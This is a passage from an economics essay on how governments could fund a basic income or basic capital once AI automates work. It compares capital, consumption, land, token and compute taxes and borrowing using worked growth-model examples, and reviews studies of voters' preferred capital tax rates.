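Owners would have good reason to resist either link. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than output and their own revenue. Even a small gap in growth rates would steadily reduce the basic income's share of output. If output grows by 25 percent a year and the basic income by 20 percent, a payment that starts at 20 percent of output falls to 13 percent after ten years, although its recipients receive six times as much.

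Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal stake in productive capital or its income. It avoids this yearly contest because the stakes grow with the capital stock. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. A stake may also be harder to take away than a basic income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, report a common worry that a basic income would depend on a fragile political bargain once people's labour is worth little. Shareholders can vote on how a company is run and collect dividends even if it moves abroad. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour they don't value highly.

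However, a public fund that owns capital keeps a fixed share of output only if it reinvests enough. Suppose the fund owns 20 percent of all capital in an economy that grows by 25 percent a year. It earns 20 percent of output and spends 2 percent of output replacing worn-out machines. If it pays out the other 18 percent, its stock of machines never grows. The payment then stays fixed in real terms but falls to about 2 percent of output after ten years, assuming that the rest of the economy keeps growing at the same rate. To preserve its stake, the fund has to reinvest 60 percent of its earnings, as the other owners do, which leaves only 8 percent of output to pay out.

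### Can AI profits pay for a basic income?

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) asks how capable AI must become before its profits can fund a universal basic income without new taxes or new jobs. He uses "rent" to mean all income from AI capital, whereas economists usually mean only earnings above what investors need in order to invest. He assumes a basic income of $12,000 a year for each American adult, which would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11 percent of output. He concludes that AI must reach five to six times the productivity of earlier automation, and that this could happen between the late 2020s and mid-century.

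The numbers don't support this threshold. In Nayebi's model, government revenue as a share of output is the product of three things: the public's share of capital income, the fraction left after operating costs, and capital's share of output. He sets the public's share at 14.5 percent, based on the effective US corporate tax rate, and operating costs at 50 to 60 percent. Even if capital earned all output, the government would receive only 5.8 to 7.3 percent of it. For revenue to reach 11 percent, capital would have to earn about 1.5 to 1.9 times total output.

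The formula reaches the threshold only because it lets capital's share rise without limit as AI improves. A related flaw in the production equation makes total output fall as AI becomes more capable, even though the equation is meant to describe a productivity gain.

Nayebi also considers having the government take more, raising the public's share to about a third. Revenue would then cover the basic income once capital earns between 66 and 83 percent of output, which full automation would bring about.

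The present public share could also fund the basic income if output grew fast enough and the payment stayed at $12,000 in today's money. If output grew by 25 percent a year, the cost would fall from 11 percent of output to 5.8 percent in about three years. Existing taxes would then be enough if capital earned nearly all income by that time. But Nayebi's calculation holds the basic income at 11 percent of output, and growth doesn't make a payment that rises with output easier to fund.

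### The main proposals on one scale

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an early plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. His American Equity Fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of private land, in cash. He estimated that companies were worth about $50 trillion and land about $30 trillion. At those values, the levy would have raised up to $2 trillion a year, or 8 to 9 percent of US output at the time.

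Many later plans concern the form of redistribution more than its size. Trammell and Ho compare basic incomes, free public services, public wealth funds and basic capital, but deliberately leave open how much of output the state collects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes Anthropic's suggestion to start with longer unemployment insurance and, if unemployment passes its historical peaks, gradually unlink payments from former wages so that they become more like a basic income. This would move from one kind of demand to another, and the cost would depend on what the new payments were tied to.

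Growiec and colleagues describe a plan for an AI dividend in which governments would auction permits to build robots and computing hardware and share the proceeds among citizens. As a rough illustration, if permits added a fifth to the price of machines, and people spent 60 percent of output on machines and permits together, the dividend would be 10 percent of output.

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, usually in proportion to the amount of text they process. If AI services made up 5 percent of output, a 20 percent tax would raise 1 percent of output. Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to become less important, because software will become abundant and most income will go to the scarcer hardware that runs it. This is true only of a tax on software earnings. The price of a token also covers the hardware, so a tax on the full price could lose less of its importance.

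Under the Windfall Clause, an older proposal, AI companies would promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. *Predistribution over Redistribution* puts the donation from a company with profits equal to 10 percent of world output at about 1.81 percent of those profits. This appears to be an error, because the clause's illustrative schedule takes 20 percent of the portion of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output. The company would therefore give about 1.8 percent of world output, or 18 percent of its profits.

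The table collects these figures. The rows for the fund, the permits and the token tax are based on the assumptions above, not on published estimates.

| Proposal | Percent of output | What happens as output grows |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 a year for each US adult | 11 | Falls to about 1 after ten years of 25 percent growth |
| Altman's equity fund | 8 to 9 | Steady if asset values keep pace with output |
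| Public fund or basic capital with 20 percent of all machines | 8 | Steady if the rest is reinvested |
| Permits that add a fifth to the price of machines | 10 | Steady if spending on machines keeps pace |
| Token tax of 20 percent | 1 | Falls if it reaches only software earnings |
| Windfall Clause, one company earning 10 percent of world output | 1.8 | Rises with the company's share of output |

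The larger proposals cluster around 10 percent of output, far below the 60 percent that American workers now earn. If all wages disappeared, a programme of that size would take about seven and a half years to bring workers back to their previous income path if output grew 30 percent a year, and almost 24 years if it grew 10 percent a year.

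## How the method of financing changes the loss of investment

Two governments can pay identical transfers and lose very different amounts of investment, because the choice of tax strongly influences whether owners cover it by consuming less or by investing less. The worked examples here are illustrative and don't come from published studies.

### Taxes on income from capital

Suppose a government takes a share τ of the income from capital, after deducting depreciation. In an AK economy, a dollar of capital earns A − δ a year after wear, so its owner keeps (1 − τ)(A − δ). The owner compares this with the discount rate, ρ, the yearly rate at which people value later benefits less than present ones. If the after-tax return is higher than the discount rate, it pays to postpone some consumption. How much owners postpone depends on σ, their willingness to shift consumption over time. In the standard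 model, their consumption, their capital and the whole economy then grow at the same rate:

g = σ[(1 − τ)(A − δ) − ρ].

If a dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year and 10 percent of capital wears out annually, the net return is 40 percent. With a discount rate of 2 percent and σ equal to 1, the economy grows by 38 percent a year without the tax and by 28 percent with a 25 percent tax. If σ is 0.5, the same tax cuts growth from 19 to 14 percent. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats 0.5 as a standard value, and the *GATE* model uses about 0.7.

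The loss in percentage points is twice as large when σ is 1, but growth falls by the same proportion in both cases, about a quarter. The wait for a hundredfold rise in output becomes 36 percent longer, going from 12 to 16 years in the faster economy and from 24 to 33 in the slower one. A tax of about 32 percent would make the wait 50 percent longer, which is the threshold for slowing growth rather than trimming it. Growth would stop only at a tax of 95 percent.

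The value of σ matters more for where the money comes from. The 25 percent tax raises revenue equal to 20 percent of gross output. When σ is 1, owners consume the same small fraction of their capital whatever the tax, so all 20 percent comes out of investment. When σ is 0.5, they cut their consumption by half of what they pay, so only 10 percent of output moves from investment to consumption. If recipients spend everything they receive, the amount diverted from investment is σ times the revenue.

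A yearly tax on wealth works the same way, but the share of investment income it takes depends on the rate of return. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposed Californian tax that would take 5 percent of billionaires' wealth over five years, or about 1 percent a year. This would take a fifth of an investor's income at a 5 percent annual return, but only a fortieth at a 40 percent return. A wealth tax that looks heavy today would therefore be light in a fast-growing automated economy, and would also raise little revenue relative to output.

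In the formula, τ is the tax on the return to new investment, which can be much lower than the rate in the tax code. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates this rate for investments that earn just enough to cover their funding costs. Dynan and colleagues cite projections of around 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings and other structures. They put the tax on existing assets and unusually high profits at about 28 percent. Korinek and Lockwood note that companies that deduct both early depreciation and interest can face a negative rate, which amounts to a subsidy. With a 40 percent return and σ at 0.5, a 6 percent tax lowers growth by only 1.2 percentage points.

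Whether companies can deduct depreciation matters more when machines wear out quickly. Suppose each dollar of machines yields 60 cents of output a year but loses 30 cents to wear, leaving a net return of 30 cents. A 25 percent tax on the full 60 cents takes 15 cents, half of the net return. If companies can deduct depreciation, the same tax takes 7.5 cents.

Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would reduce growth much more under full automation than it does now, but they see large inheritances as a good target. They report that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money left over because someone died sooner than planned, so taxing it would discourage less saving than taxing the living. The tax could still reduce investment if heirs would have kept the money in machines and recipients of the transfers spend it on holidays. Those machines would not be built, even though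 nobody saved less in anticipation of the tax.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a tax on capital would fail even if every country adopted it. He argues that savers require a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after tax and depreciation. If a tax pushes the return below that, they consume instead of investing. Machines become scarcer and earn more, until savers again receive the return they require. With fewer machines to work with, workers earn lower wages, so in the long run they pay the tax instead of the owners.

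This is a serious objection to high taxes on capital while people still earn substantial wages. It doesn't apply in an AK economy, where the return on machines doesn't rise when they are scarce and there are no wages to reduce, so owners bear the tax. They can still consume more of their wealth in response, as Albrecht says, but an after-tax return of 30 percent is so far above 5 percent that they would keep accumulating, though more slowly.

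His objection is stronger if machines barely repay their cost. Albrecht considers it plausible that advanced AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, mostly through obsolescence. If capital really disappeared at that rate and yielded 36 percent, the net return would be 6 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent, a 50 percent tax would then stop growth. At a net return of 40 percent, only a tax of more than 90 percent would stop it.

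### Taxes on consumption

Korinek and Lockwood argue that once labour income has disappeared, governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption. They show that in an AK economy a constant consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, leaves the reward for saving unchanged.

Suppose consumption is taxed at 50 percent. An owner with $150 can buy goods worth $100 today and pay $50 in tax. If she instead invests the $150 at a 40 percent return, she has $210 next year, enough to buy goods worth $140 and pay $70 in tax. By waiting she gets 40 percent more goods, as she would without the tax. Under a 25 percent tax on capital income, she would get only 30 percent more.

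In their model, replacing a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. As the consumption tax rises without limit, everyone's consumption approaches the same level, yet owners still have the full incentive to invest. The result depends on the assumptions that people respond to the rate of return in the same way, that they can borrow freely, and that their ability to earn doesn't change over time.

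In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax paid back equally creates no inefficiency in an AK economy. But they write that taxing consumption would slow growth in much the same way as redistributing capital, because the rich tend to save more, so continually moving money from them to the poor "in any form" reduces total saving.

A model economy with two groups can test both claims. Owners hold all the capital, have a σ of 0.5 and discount the future at 2 percent a year. Everyone else owns nothing and spends whatever the government pays them. Without transfers, owners consume 42 percent of output and invest 58 percent, and the economy grows by 19 percent a year.

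Now the government wants to give the other group consumption worth 20 percent of output. If it uses the 25 percent tax on capital income, owners reduce their consumption from 42 to 32 percent of output, investment falls from 58 to 48 percent, and growth falls from 19 to 14 percent. If it uses a consumption tax, it needs a rate of about 91 percent. Owners still spend 42 percent of output, but 20 points of that go to tax, so they consume only 22 percent. Investment stays at 58 percent of output and growth at 19 percent, even though the money has moved from people who invest most of their income to people who invest none.

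So Korinek and Lockwood's result still holds here, even though the two groups save very differently. Growth depends on total consumption, which does not rise in this case because the recipients consume only what the owners have given up.

Trammell and Patel's point matters if recipients have savings of their own. If they own a tenth of the capital and stop adding to it once they have a guaranteed income, net investment falls by a tenth and growth drops from 19 to about 17 percent. Growth then gradually recovers, because the owners' capital keeps growing at 19 percent and makes up a growing share of the total. Recipients who borrow against future payments would cause a similar temporary slowdown. Trammell and Patel are right that this kind of redistribution can slow growth under any tax, but a consumption tax avoids the much larger loss of discouraging owners from investing.

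A more serious problem is that a consumption tax can't transfer more than owners would have consumed. In the economy with σ at 1, owners consume only 4 percent of output and invest the other 96, so even an enormous consumption tax could give everyone else no more than 4 percent. To provide 10 or 20 percent, the government would have to take money that owners were going to invest. This is why Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing capital directly in a later stage, when AI systems or owners who already have all they want reinvest nearly everything.

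Consumption taxes can finance large transfers with little loss of investment if rich owners consume a lot, but only small transfers if they consume little. Owners consume least in the economies that grow fastest, so transfers financed this way are most limited there.

The government could achieve much the same result by owning machines. Korinek and Lockwood's formula equates a consumption tax of 91 percent with a one-time levy of about 48 percent on existing capital. If the government kept that capital in a fund and reinvested 58 percent of its output, as private owners do, it could pay out 20 percent of the economy's output without slowing growth. But if it spent the levy at once, it would use up almost half the capital stock. Fear of another levy would also discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected consumption tax is a hidden levy on existing wealth, so it could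 raise the same fear.

The tax also has to stay constant. If owners expect the rate to rise from 50 to 100 percent next year, the $210 in the earlier example will buy only $105 of goods, and the reward for waiting will drop from 40 to 5 percent. If they expect a cut, they have an extra reason to wait. Trammell and Patel warn that when a government can't commit to a rate, the rich may shift their consumption to years when the tax is low. This could happen with a programme whose cost shrinks as a share of output, since owners would foresee falling tax rates. Investment would rise for a while, but revenue would arrive too late for people who had just lost their wages.

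High consumption tax rates are also hard to enforce. Korinek and Lockwood mention black markets, evasion and goods made at home, and conclude that once a government has reached the highest workable consumption tax, it should add some tax on capital income. The first few points of a capital tax do little harm to investment and fund a useful amount of redistribution, but each further point does more harm than the last. They calculate that raising all present US tax revenue from consumption would require a rate of 37.5 percent. If only 42 percent of output went to consumption, the rate would have to be about 60 percent to raise the same revenue.

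Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried because he expects low consumption tax rates to be enough in a world made rich by AI. That depends on whether voters want a fixed payment or one that rises with output. In the two-group economy, a basic income of $12,000 a year that starts at 11 percent of output would at first need a consumption tax of about 36 percent. If output grew by 19 percent a year, the rate needed after ten years would be about 5 percent with a fixed payment, but still about 36 percent with a payment that rose with output.

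Weinzierl also calls discouraged investment "at most a minor concern" once abundance is everywhere, and thinks that taxing capital could strengthen people's belief that the economic system is legitimate. This is a judgment about how much the lost investment matters, and it doesn't change how much a tax would delay growth. The judgment is most convincing late in automation, because abundance is still some way off when wages first disappear.

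Trammell and Patel prefer taxes on capital for a different reason. A consumption tax can equalise what people consume while a few people still own nearly all the machines and hold the power that comes with them. Voters who care about this concentration may accept slower growth in exchange for wider ownership.

### Land, natural resources and monopoly profits

The normal return is the minimum an investor needs in order to invest, and rent is anything earned above it. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent doesn't, because the investment would still be worth making. For example, a higher tax on an empty field doesn't reduce the supply of land.

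Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the owners of several things besides land may earn rents in an automated economy, including radio frequencies, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths and data that nobody can reproduce. They also warn that the supply of some of these may be less fixed than it looks. High prices for rare earths, for example, encourage companies to search for new deposits, and a heavy tax would discourage the search.

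The main weakness of such taxes is that they can't raise much, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income today. Trammell and Patel point out that a government can't take more than all of that income, because nobody would want to own a field that cost more in tax than it earned. Even a 100 percent tax would therefore pay for less than half of a $12,000 basic income for American adults. The limit is higher if the tax also covers urban land, which is valuable because it is close to other people and businesses. In the very long run, natural resources might earn nearly all income, once solar panels and robot factories cover the planet.

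A tax on land rent that leaves incentives unchanged can still reduce investment if landowners would have saved more of the rent than recipients do. But owners who plan far ahead might not have saved any of it. They would treat the rent as a permanent income that grows with the economy, spend all of it and save from their other income. Taxing the rent would then reduce only their consumption.

Monopoly profits might be a larger source of revenue, since a few companies could come to dominate AI. But these rents are hard to recognise. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in new AI systems. Nine fail, and the tenth ends up with $14 billion. The tenth company looks extraordinarily profitable, but the ten together earned 40 percent, which is the normal return in this economy. If the government took 90 percent of everything the winner earned above 40 percent, investors would get back about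 $2.7 billion of the $10 billion they had put in, and few would try again.

A cash-flow tax handles this better. It lets companies deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately but gives them no deduction for interest. If a company spends $100 on servers and the tax rate is 25 percent, the deduction saves it $25, so it pays only $75. If the servers bring in $140 a year later, the government takes $35 and leaves $105. The company has earned 40 percent on its $75, the same as it would have without the tax. In effect, the government has paid a quarter of the cost and received a quarter of the proceeds.

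Korinek and Lockwood point out that the method works fully only if the government also shares losses, which is hard to arrange. The government would have to pay each of the nine failed companies $250 million. Revenue is also limited. If no company earns rents, the tax base is output minus investment, which is what owners take out to consume, so a cash-flow tax on ordinary profits becomes a consumption tax collected from companies.

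### Taxes on computers and AI services

Many proposals would tax AI itself. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper, attributes their variety to AI being intangible, mobile and part of many different services, which makes it harder to tax than a physical machine. The effect on investment depends less on the tax's name than on whether it falls on machines or on final consumption.

A token tax can fall on either consumption or investment. *Position* (2026), which favours token taxes, proposes a percentage tax on the price AI companies charge for each unit of text, applied to final AI services so that it doesn't discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood agree that a token tax on households works like a consumption tax, and suggest exempting businesses, as value-added taxes do. But under full automation, AI systems would do most of their work for companies, designing chips, running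 mines and managing factories. The tax may raise little revenue if it exempts that work, but it makes new machines more expensive if it doesn't.

Growiec and colleagues add that owners of AI software might avoid the tax by manipulating the software's price, which is arguably easier than disguising income from hardware. For example, a company that ran both the models and the data centres could charge very little for tokens and a lot for the use of its computers.

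A tax on buying computers or robots reduces investment the most per dollar raised. Suppose a permanent tax adds a fifth to the price of every machine, as in the permit plan that would pay a dividend of about 10 percent of output. Each dollar buys fewer machines, so the net return on new investment falls from 40 percent to about 32 percent. With σ at 0.5, growth falls from 19 percent to about 15 percent. A tax on capital income that raised the same amount would lower growth only to about 16.5 percent.

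The purchase tax reduces investment more than a tax on capital income does because it falls only on new machines, while a capital income tax falls on both old and new ones. Existing machines become more valuable when new ones cost more, so their owners hardly reduce their consumption, and most of the money has to come from investment. This larger loss of investment is a considerable drawback of permits and compute taxes as sources of revenue, although governments may have other reasons for wanting fewer machines.

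Some models even favour subsidising AI. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the best policy taxes traditional capital and subsidises AI capital. In this model, AI raises manual workers' pay relative to that of cognitive workers, so cognitive workers are less tempted to work less in order to qualify for the tax treatment of lower earners. This argument may have some force while people work, but it no longer applies once wages disappear.

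### Borrowing

A government can also pay for transfers by selling bonds. Owners who buy bonds instead of machines don't feel poorer, because they still have assets that pay a return, so they consume as much as before. If recipients spend the money, investment falls by the full amount of the transfer. Owners would consume less only if they expected future taxes to repay the debt and started saving for them.

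Borrowing while output is small and repaying once it is large postpones the taxes but not the loss of investment, because the food, clothing and medical care that recipients consume this year have to come from this year's output, unless another country supplies them. If growth is accelerating, an early loss also causes the longest delay.

The table compares four ways to provide people who own no capital with consumption worth about 10 percent of output. All figures except the growth rates are percentages of gross output. The figures are based on a σ of 0.5, a net return before tax of 40 percent, and the assumption that recipients spend everything. The borrowing row covers only the first year.

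| Method | Owners' consumption | Investment | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 42 | 58 | 19% |
| Consumption tax of 31 percent | 32 | 58 | 19% |
| Capital income tax of 12.5 percent | 37 | 53 | 16.5% |
| Tax that adds a fifth to the price of machines | 40 | 50 | 15% |
| Borrowing, with no expected taxes | 42 | 48 | 14% |

The government would also pay high interest on its debt. Investors who can earn 40 percent a year on machines won't lend to the government for much less, unless they value the safety of its bonds. If the government borrows 1 percent of output once, at 40 percent interest, and keeps borrowing to cover the interest, the debt reaches 5 percent of output after ten years of 19 percent growth and about 26 percent after twenty. If owners are patient enough that the economy grows 38 percent a year, the debt grows only slightly faster than output and is about 1.2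 percent of output after ten years.

Existing debt could also become a burden. Dynan and colleagues report official projections in which US federal debt rises from 101 percent of output in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. The same forecasters expect interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If the rate on the whole debt eventually reached 40 percent while output grew by 19 percent, the government would need a surplus before interest of roughly a fifth of output to keep the debt at its present share of output. Long-term bonds that already pay a low fixed rate would help, because their value would shrink quickly relative to output.

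Borrowing is less harmful if the government uses the money to buy productive assets. When it sells bonds to buy company shares for a public fund, investors swap one asset for another, and nobody consumes more. If the fund earned 40 percent while the government paid 10 percent on its bonds, a fund worth 10 percent of output would bring in 4 percent of output a year and cost 1 percent in interest. Dynan and colleagues describe such a fund as a leveraged bet on business capital. If share prices collapsed, taxpayers would still owe the full debt.

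### What past taxes did to growth

Stokey and Rebelo (1995), in *Growth Effects of Flat-Rate Taxes*, reviewed estimates of how much tax reform could raise US growth, which ranged from zero in Lucas (1990) to eight percentage points in Jones, Manuelli and Rossi (1993). They traced the differences to assumptions about how income is divided between labour and capital, how fast capital wears out, how willing people are to shift consumption over time, and how readily they work more when they keep more of their pay. They concluded, like Lucas, that tax reform would have little or no effect on US growth.

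American history supports them. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2012), in *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth*, recount Stokey and Rebelo's finding that federal income tax revenue rose from less than 2 percent of output before 1940 to about 15 percent in the early 1940s, yet average growth before and after the Second World War did not differ statistically. Jaimovich and Rebelo also found no significant link between growth and taxes on labour or capital in rich countries between 1965 and 2010, after controlling for other influences. An older study of 125 countries had found links that depended on the choice of countries and controls.

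In the review *Would Bigger Government Hurt the Economy?*, Bakija (2016) reports that the countries that cut their top income tax rates most didn't grow faster than others. In another review, Gale and Samwick (2016) explain why tax cuts don't necessarily enlarge an economy. A lower rate increases the reward for each extra hour of work or dollar of saving, but it also leaves people with more income, so they have less need to work and save.

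Taxes can still reduce the level of output. Jaimovich and Rebelo cite Christina and David Romer, who found that a US tax increase worth 1 percent of output lowers output by 3 percent in the short run. Such losses can occur without changing long-run growth as long as labour is the bottleneck.

The evidence can't settle what would happen under full automation. It suggests that present-day economies are not AK economies, and few economists now think they are. But full automation would change some of the conditions that Stokey and Rebelo identified as decisive. Capital would receive nearly all income, and the effect of taxes on people's willingness to work would no longer matter. The evidence also comes mostly from governments that kept tax rates moderate, and Jaimovich and Rebelo argue that very high rates would do disproportionate harm.

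Even if the growth formula already applied today, its effects would be hard to see. Suppose capital earns 8 percent after depreciation and σ is 0.5. Raising the tax on capital income by 13 percentage points, about as much as federal income tax revenue rose as a share of output, would lower growth by half a percentage point a year. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in a century that included the Great Depression and two world wars. With a return of 40 percent, the same tax increase would lower growth by 2.6 percentage points a year.

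## What tax rate people without capital would choose

People who own no capital gain from taxing those who do, but the rate that serves them best is usually well below 100 percent. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) gives the classic explanation. In its model, everyone pays the same share of their earnings in tax and the government divides the revenue equally, so anyone who earns less than the average receives more than they pay. The less people earn, the higher the tax rate they prefer, so under majority rule the voter with the middle income decides. That voter gains from some redistribution because a few very high incomes pull the average above the middle income.

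The voter stops short of taking everything because people work less when they keep less of their pay. Let m be the average income divided by the deciding voter's income, and suppose that total earnings rise by e percent when people keep a 1 percent larger share of them. If the payment itself doesn't affect how much people work, the voter's preferred tax rate is

t = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + me).

With e at 0.25, a voter with average earnings wants no tax. A voter who earns about three quarters of the average (m = 1.3) wants a rate of 48 percent. A voter who earns nothing wants 80 percent, because that rate raises the most revenue. These values are illustrative.

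Meltzer and Richard's model has no capital or saving, so the only harm a tax does in it is to reduce the hours people work this year. A tax on machine owners, however, lowers growth, and with it the revenue of every later year. So although full automation would leave most voters with no earnings, we can't infer from the model that they would choose the highest rate that still raises revenue. Meltzer and Richard wrote that a fuller theory would need a growing economy. Their much later paper, *A positive theory of economic growth and the distribution of income* (2015), models one, but it is still an economy of workers.

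### Voters who live on wages

Alesina and Rodrik (1991), in *Distributive Politics and Economic Growth*, studied the conflict between workers and owners in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. Capitalists own all the capital, and workers spend everything they earn. Production needs capital, labour and public services such as law and order. Each year the government taxes capital at a percentage of its value and can spend the revenue on public services or give it to workers. Both groups have logarithmic utility, so a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. This also means that σ, their willingness to shift consumption over time, is 1.

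In the main example, workers and capitalists both discount the future at 5 percent a year. A government that serves only capitalists taxes capital at 14.1 percent a year to pay for services, and the economy grows by 9.06 percent a year. A government that serves only workers sets the tax at 18.6 percent, and growth is 8.75 percent. The higher tax delays a hundredfold rise in output by less than two years, from about 51 years to about 53.

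The gap is small because workers' wages rise with the capital stock, so slow growth hurts them too. The example is weak evidence about transfers, however, because nobody in it receives any. Public services raise wages so much that even the workers' government spends every dollar on those services.

The 1994 article of the same title still concludes that only a government concerned solely with pure capitalists would maximise growth. Alesina and Rodrik also let people own different mixtures of capital and labour and vote on the tax. With somewhat different settings, growth is 8.72 percent when everyone owns the same amount of capital and 8.63 percent when the deciding voter owns none. In this model, even extreme inequality hardly changes growth as long as voters earn wages.

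Impatience can change the chosen tax rate much more. In another example, workers discount the future at 30 percent a year and capitalists still at 5 percent. A government that serves only workers taxes capital at 38.1 percent, and growth drops to 3.19 percent. But if the government gives capitalists a quarter of the weight, growth is 8.98 percent. A permanent extra point of growth is worth 36 times as much to someone who discounts at 5 percent as to someone who discounts at 30 percent, so giving patient people a small weight is enough to keep taxes low.

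A government reaches that compromise when it can't bind its successors. If it could, it would tax heavily at first, to please impatient workers, and promise capitalists lower taxes later. With three quarters of the weight on workers, growth would start at about 5 percent and climb towards 9.06 percent. But later governments would have no reason to keep the promise, since they would face impatient workers too.

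Alesina and Rodrik also compared growth across countries between 1960 and 1985. Among 24 democracies, growth tended to be faster where incomes were more equal, but they found no significant link among 43 non-democracies. This fits their theory but doesn't show that taxes were the reason. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that tests often reject the idea that inequality leads to larger governments.

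### When wages disappear

Under full automation, voters no longer share in growth through their wages. Suppose that their only income is a yearly tax on capital. Let τ now be the share of the capital stock's value that the government takes each year, so that voters receive and consume τK. Owners with logarithmic utility consume a fraction of their capital equal to their discount rate, ρ, whatever the tax. The rest of the net return goes into new machines, and capital grows at

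g = A − δ − ρ − τ.

Each extra point of tax therefore costs one point of growth. Voters also have logarithmic utility, and they discount the future at a rate v. Adding up the discounted value of all their future consumption gives

(ln τ + ln K₀) / v + g / v²,

where K₀ is the capital stock at the start. Raising τ a little has two effects. Voters receive a larger share of capital for ever, which adds 1/(τv) for each unit of extra tax. Growth also falls by the same amount as the tax rises, which subtracts 1/v². Voters do best when the two are equal, and that happens when

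τ = v.

For voters without capital, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals their discount rate. Alesina and Rodrik's equations give the same rule for a workers' government that pays transfers.

For example, suppose voters who take 5 percent of capital a year consider taking 6 percent. Their income would immediately be a fifth higher, but it would then grow one percentage point a year more slowly, and after about 18 years it would be lower than if they had kept taking 5 percent. Voters who discount future income at 5 percent a year wouldn't find the increase worthwhile, but those who discount it at 30 percent care so little about income 18 years away that they would take much more than 6 percent.

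Under this rule, voters give up one percentage point of growth for each point of their discount rate. In the earlier AK economy, with a 40 percent net return and capital worth two years' output, growth without taxes is 38 percent a year if the owners' σ is 1. Voters who discount at 5 percent take 10 percent of output, which lowers growth to 33 percent and makes the wait for a hundredfold rise 15 percent longer. Voters who discount at 30 percent take 60 percent of output, which lowers growth to 8 percent and lengthens the wait from 12 years to 58. Voters who discount at about 12.7 percent would lengthen the wait by half, the threshold at which a tax counts as slowing growth rather than trimming it.

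In this calculation, better technology doesn't change the tax that voters want. Voters who discount the future at 5 percent a year would take 5 percent of capital a year. That tax matters less the faster the economy could grow, but it can shrink the economy if machines barely repay their cost. With a net return of only 6 percent, voters would knowingly use up capital, and the economy would shrink by 1 percent a year.

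If owners are less willing to postpone consumption, voters choose a higher tax. When the owners' σ is 0.5, each point of tax lowers growth by only half a point, so voters who discount at 5 percent tax capital at 10 percent a year, provided everyone expects the rate to stay the same. Voters again give up five points of growth, as they did with the earlier 25 percent tax on capital income, which lowered growth from 19 to 14 percent.

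Voters who own some capital want a lower tax than those who own none. Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility and the same discount rate, v, and the government shares the revenue equally among all citizens. A voter who owns a fraction x of the average person's capital then wants a tax rate of v(1 − x). At a discount rate of 5 percent, someone with no capital wants 5 percent, someone with half the average wants 2.5 percent, and someone with the average wants none. Universal basic capital would therefore weaken the demand for taxes as well as replace some of the transfers.

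Voters who can also tax consumption have less reason to tax capital. In the economy that grows by 38 percent, owners consume 2 percent of their capital a year. A very high consumption tax could transfer nearly all of that consumption to voters without affecting growth. Voters who discount at 5 percent would then want only 3 more points from a tax on capital, and they would want none if they were as patient as the owners. Much of the lost growth therefore comes from taxing capital instead of consumption, although such a high consumption tax would be hard to enforce.

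The calculations in this part are illustrative and, apart from the rule itself, don't come from published studies.

### Harvesting a growing stock of machines

Korinek and Lockwood reach almost the same rule in their model of the later stage, when consumption taxes no longer raise enough. An AI entity owns all the capital, spends some of its resources on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on a tax on the AI's capital, and the government must decide how much to collect each year and how much to leave to grow.

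Three symbols describe the problem. A is now everything that a unit of capital yields after a year, including the part of the capital that hasn't worn out. γ is the share of those resources that the AI entity doesn't spend on its own goals, so γA is what remains for taxes and reinvestment. If γA is 1.2, capital worth $100 leaves $120 for these uses at the end of the year. β is people's yearly discount factor. If β is 0.96, people value a benefit next year at 96 percent of the same benefit this year.

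With logarithmic utility, the best tax is

τ = 1 − β,

or 4 percent when β is 0.96. This is the earlier rule in yearly steps. The rate sounds low, but it applies to the whole stock and not just to the year's gain. When $100 grows to $120, the tax takes $4.80, which is 24 percent of the $20 gain.

If people's σ differs from 1, the formula becomes

τ = 1 − β^σ (γA)^(σ−1).

Consumption is a constant share of capital, so the two must grow at the same rate. People who invest at a yearly return of γA want their consumption to grow by a factor of (βγA)^σ each year. After the tax, capital grows by a factor of (1 − τ)γA. Setting these factors equal and solving for τ gives the formula.

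The table uses a β of 0.96. Korinek and Lockwood give the 11 percent figure, and the other figures for a σ of 0.5 follow from their formula.

| What $100 becomes in a year before tax | Tax, σ = 1 | Growth, σ = 1 | Tax, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 4% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| $200 | 4% | 92% | 31% | 39% |
| $1,000 | 4% | 860% | 69% | 210% |

People should consume a larger share when investment pays better. Faster growth raises the return on each dollar invested, but it also makes people much richer by the time they receive the proceeds, so each extra dollar is worth less to them.

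If capital doubles every year, an extra dollar invested now becomes two next year. If people's consumption also doubles by then and their utility is logarithmic, each extra dollar is worth half as much to them, so investing the dollar is worth the same as consuming it now. When σ is 0.5, each extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, so the two together are worth half the original dollar and people do better to consume more now. They keep raising the tax until growth falls to about 39 percent, where investing an extra dollar is again worth the same to them as consuming it.

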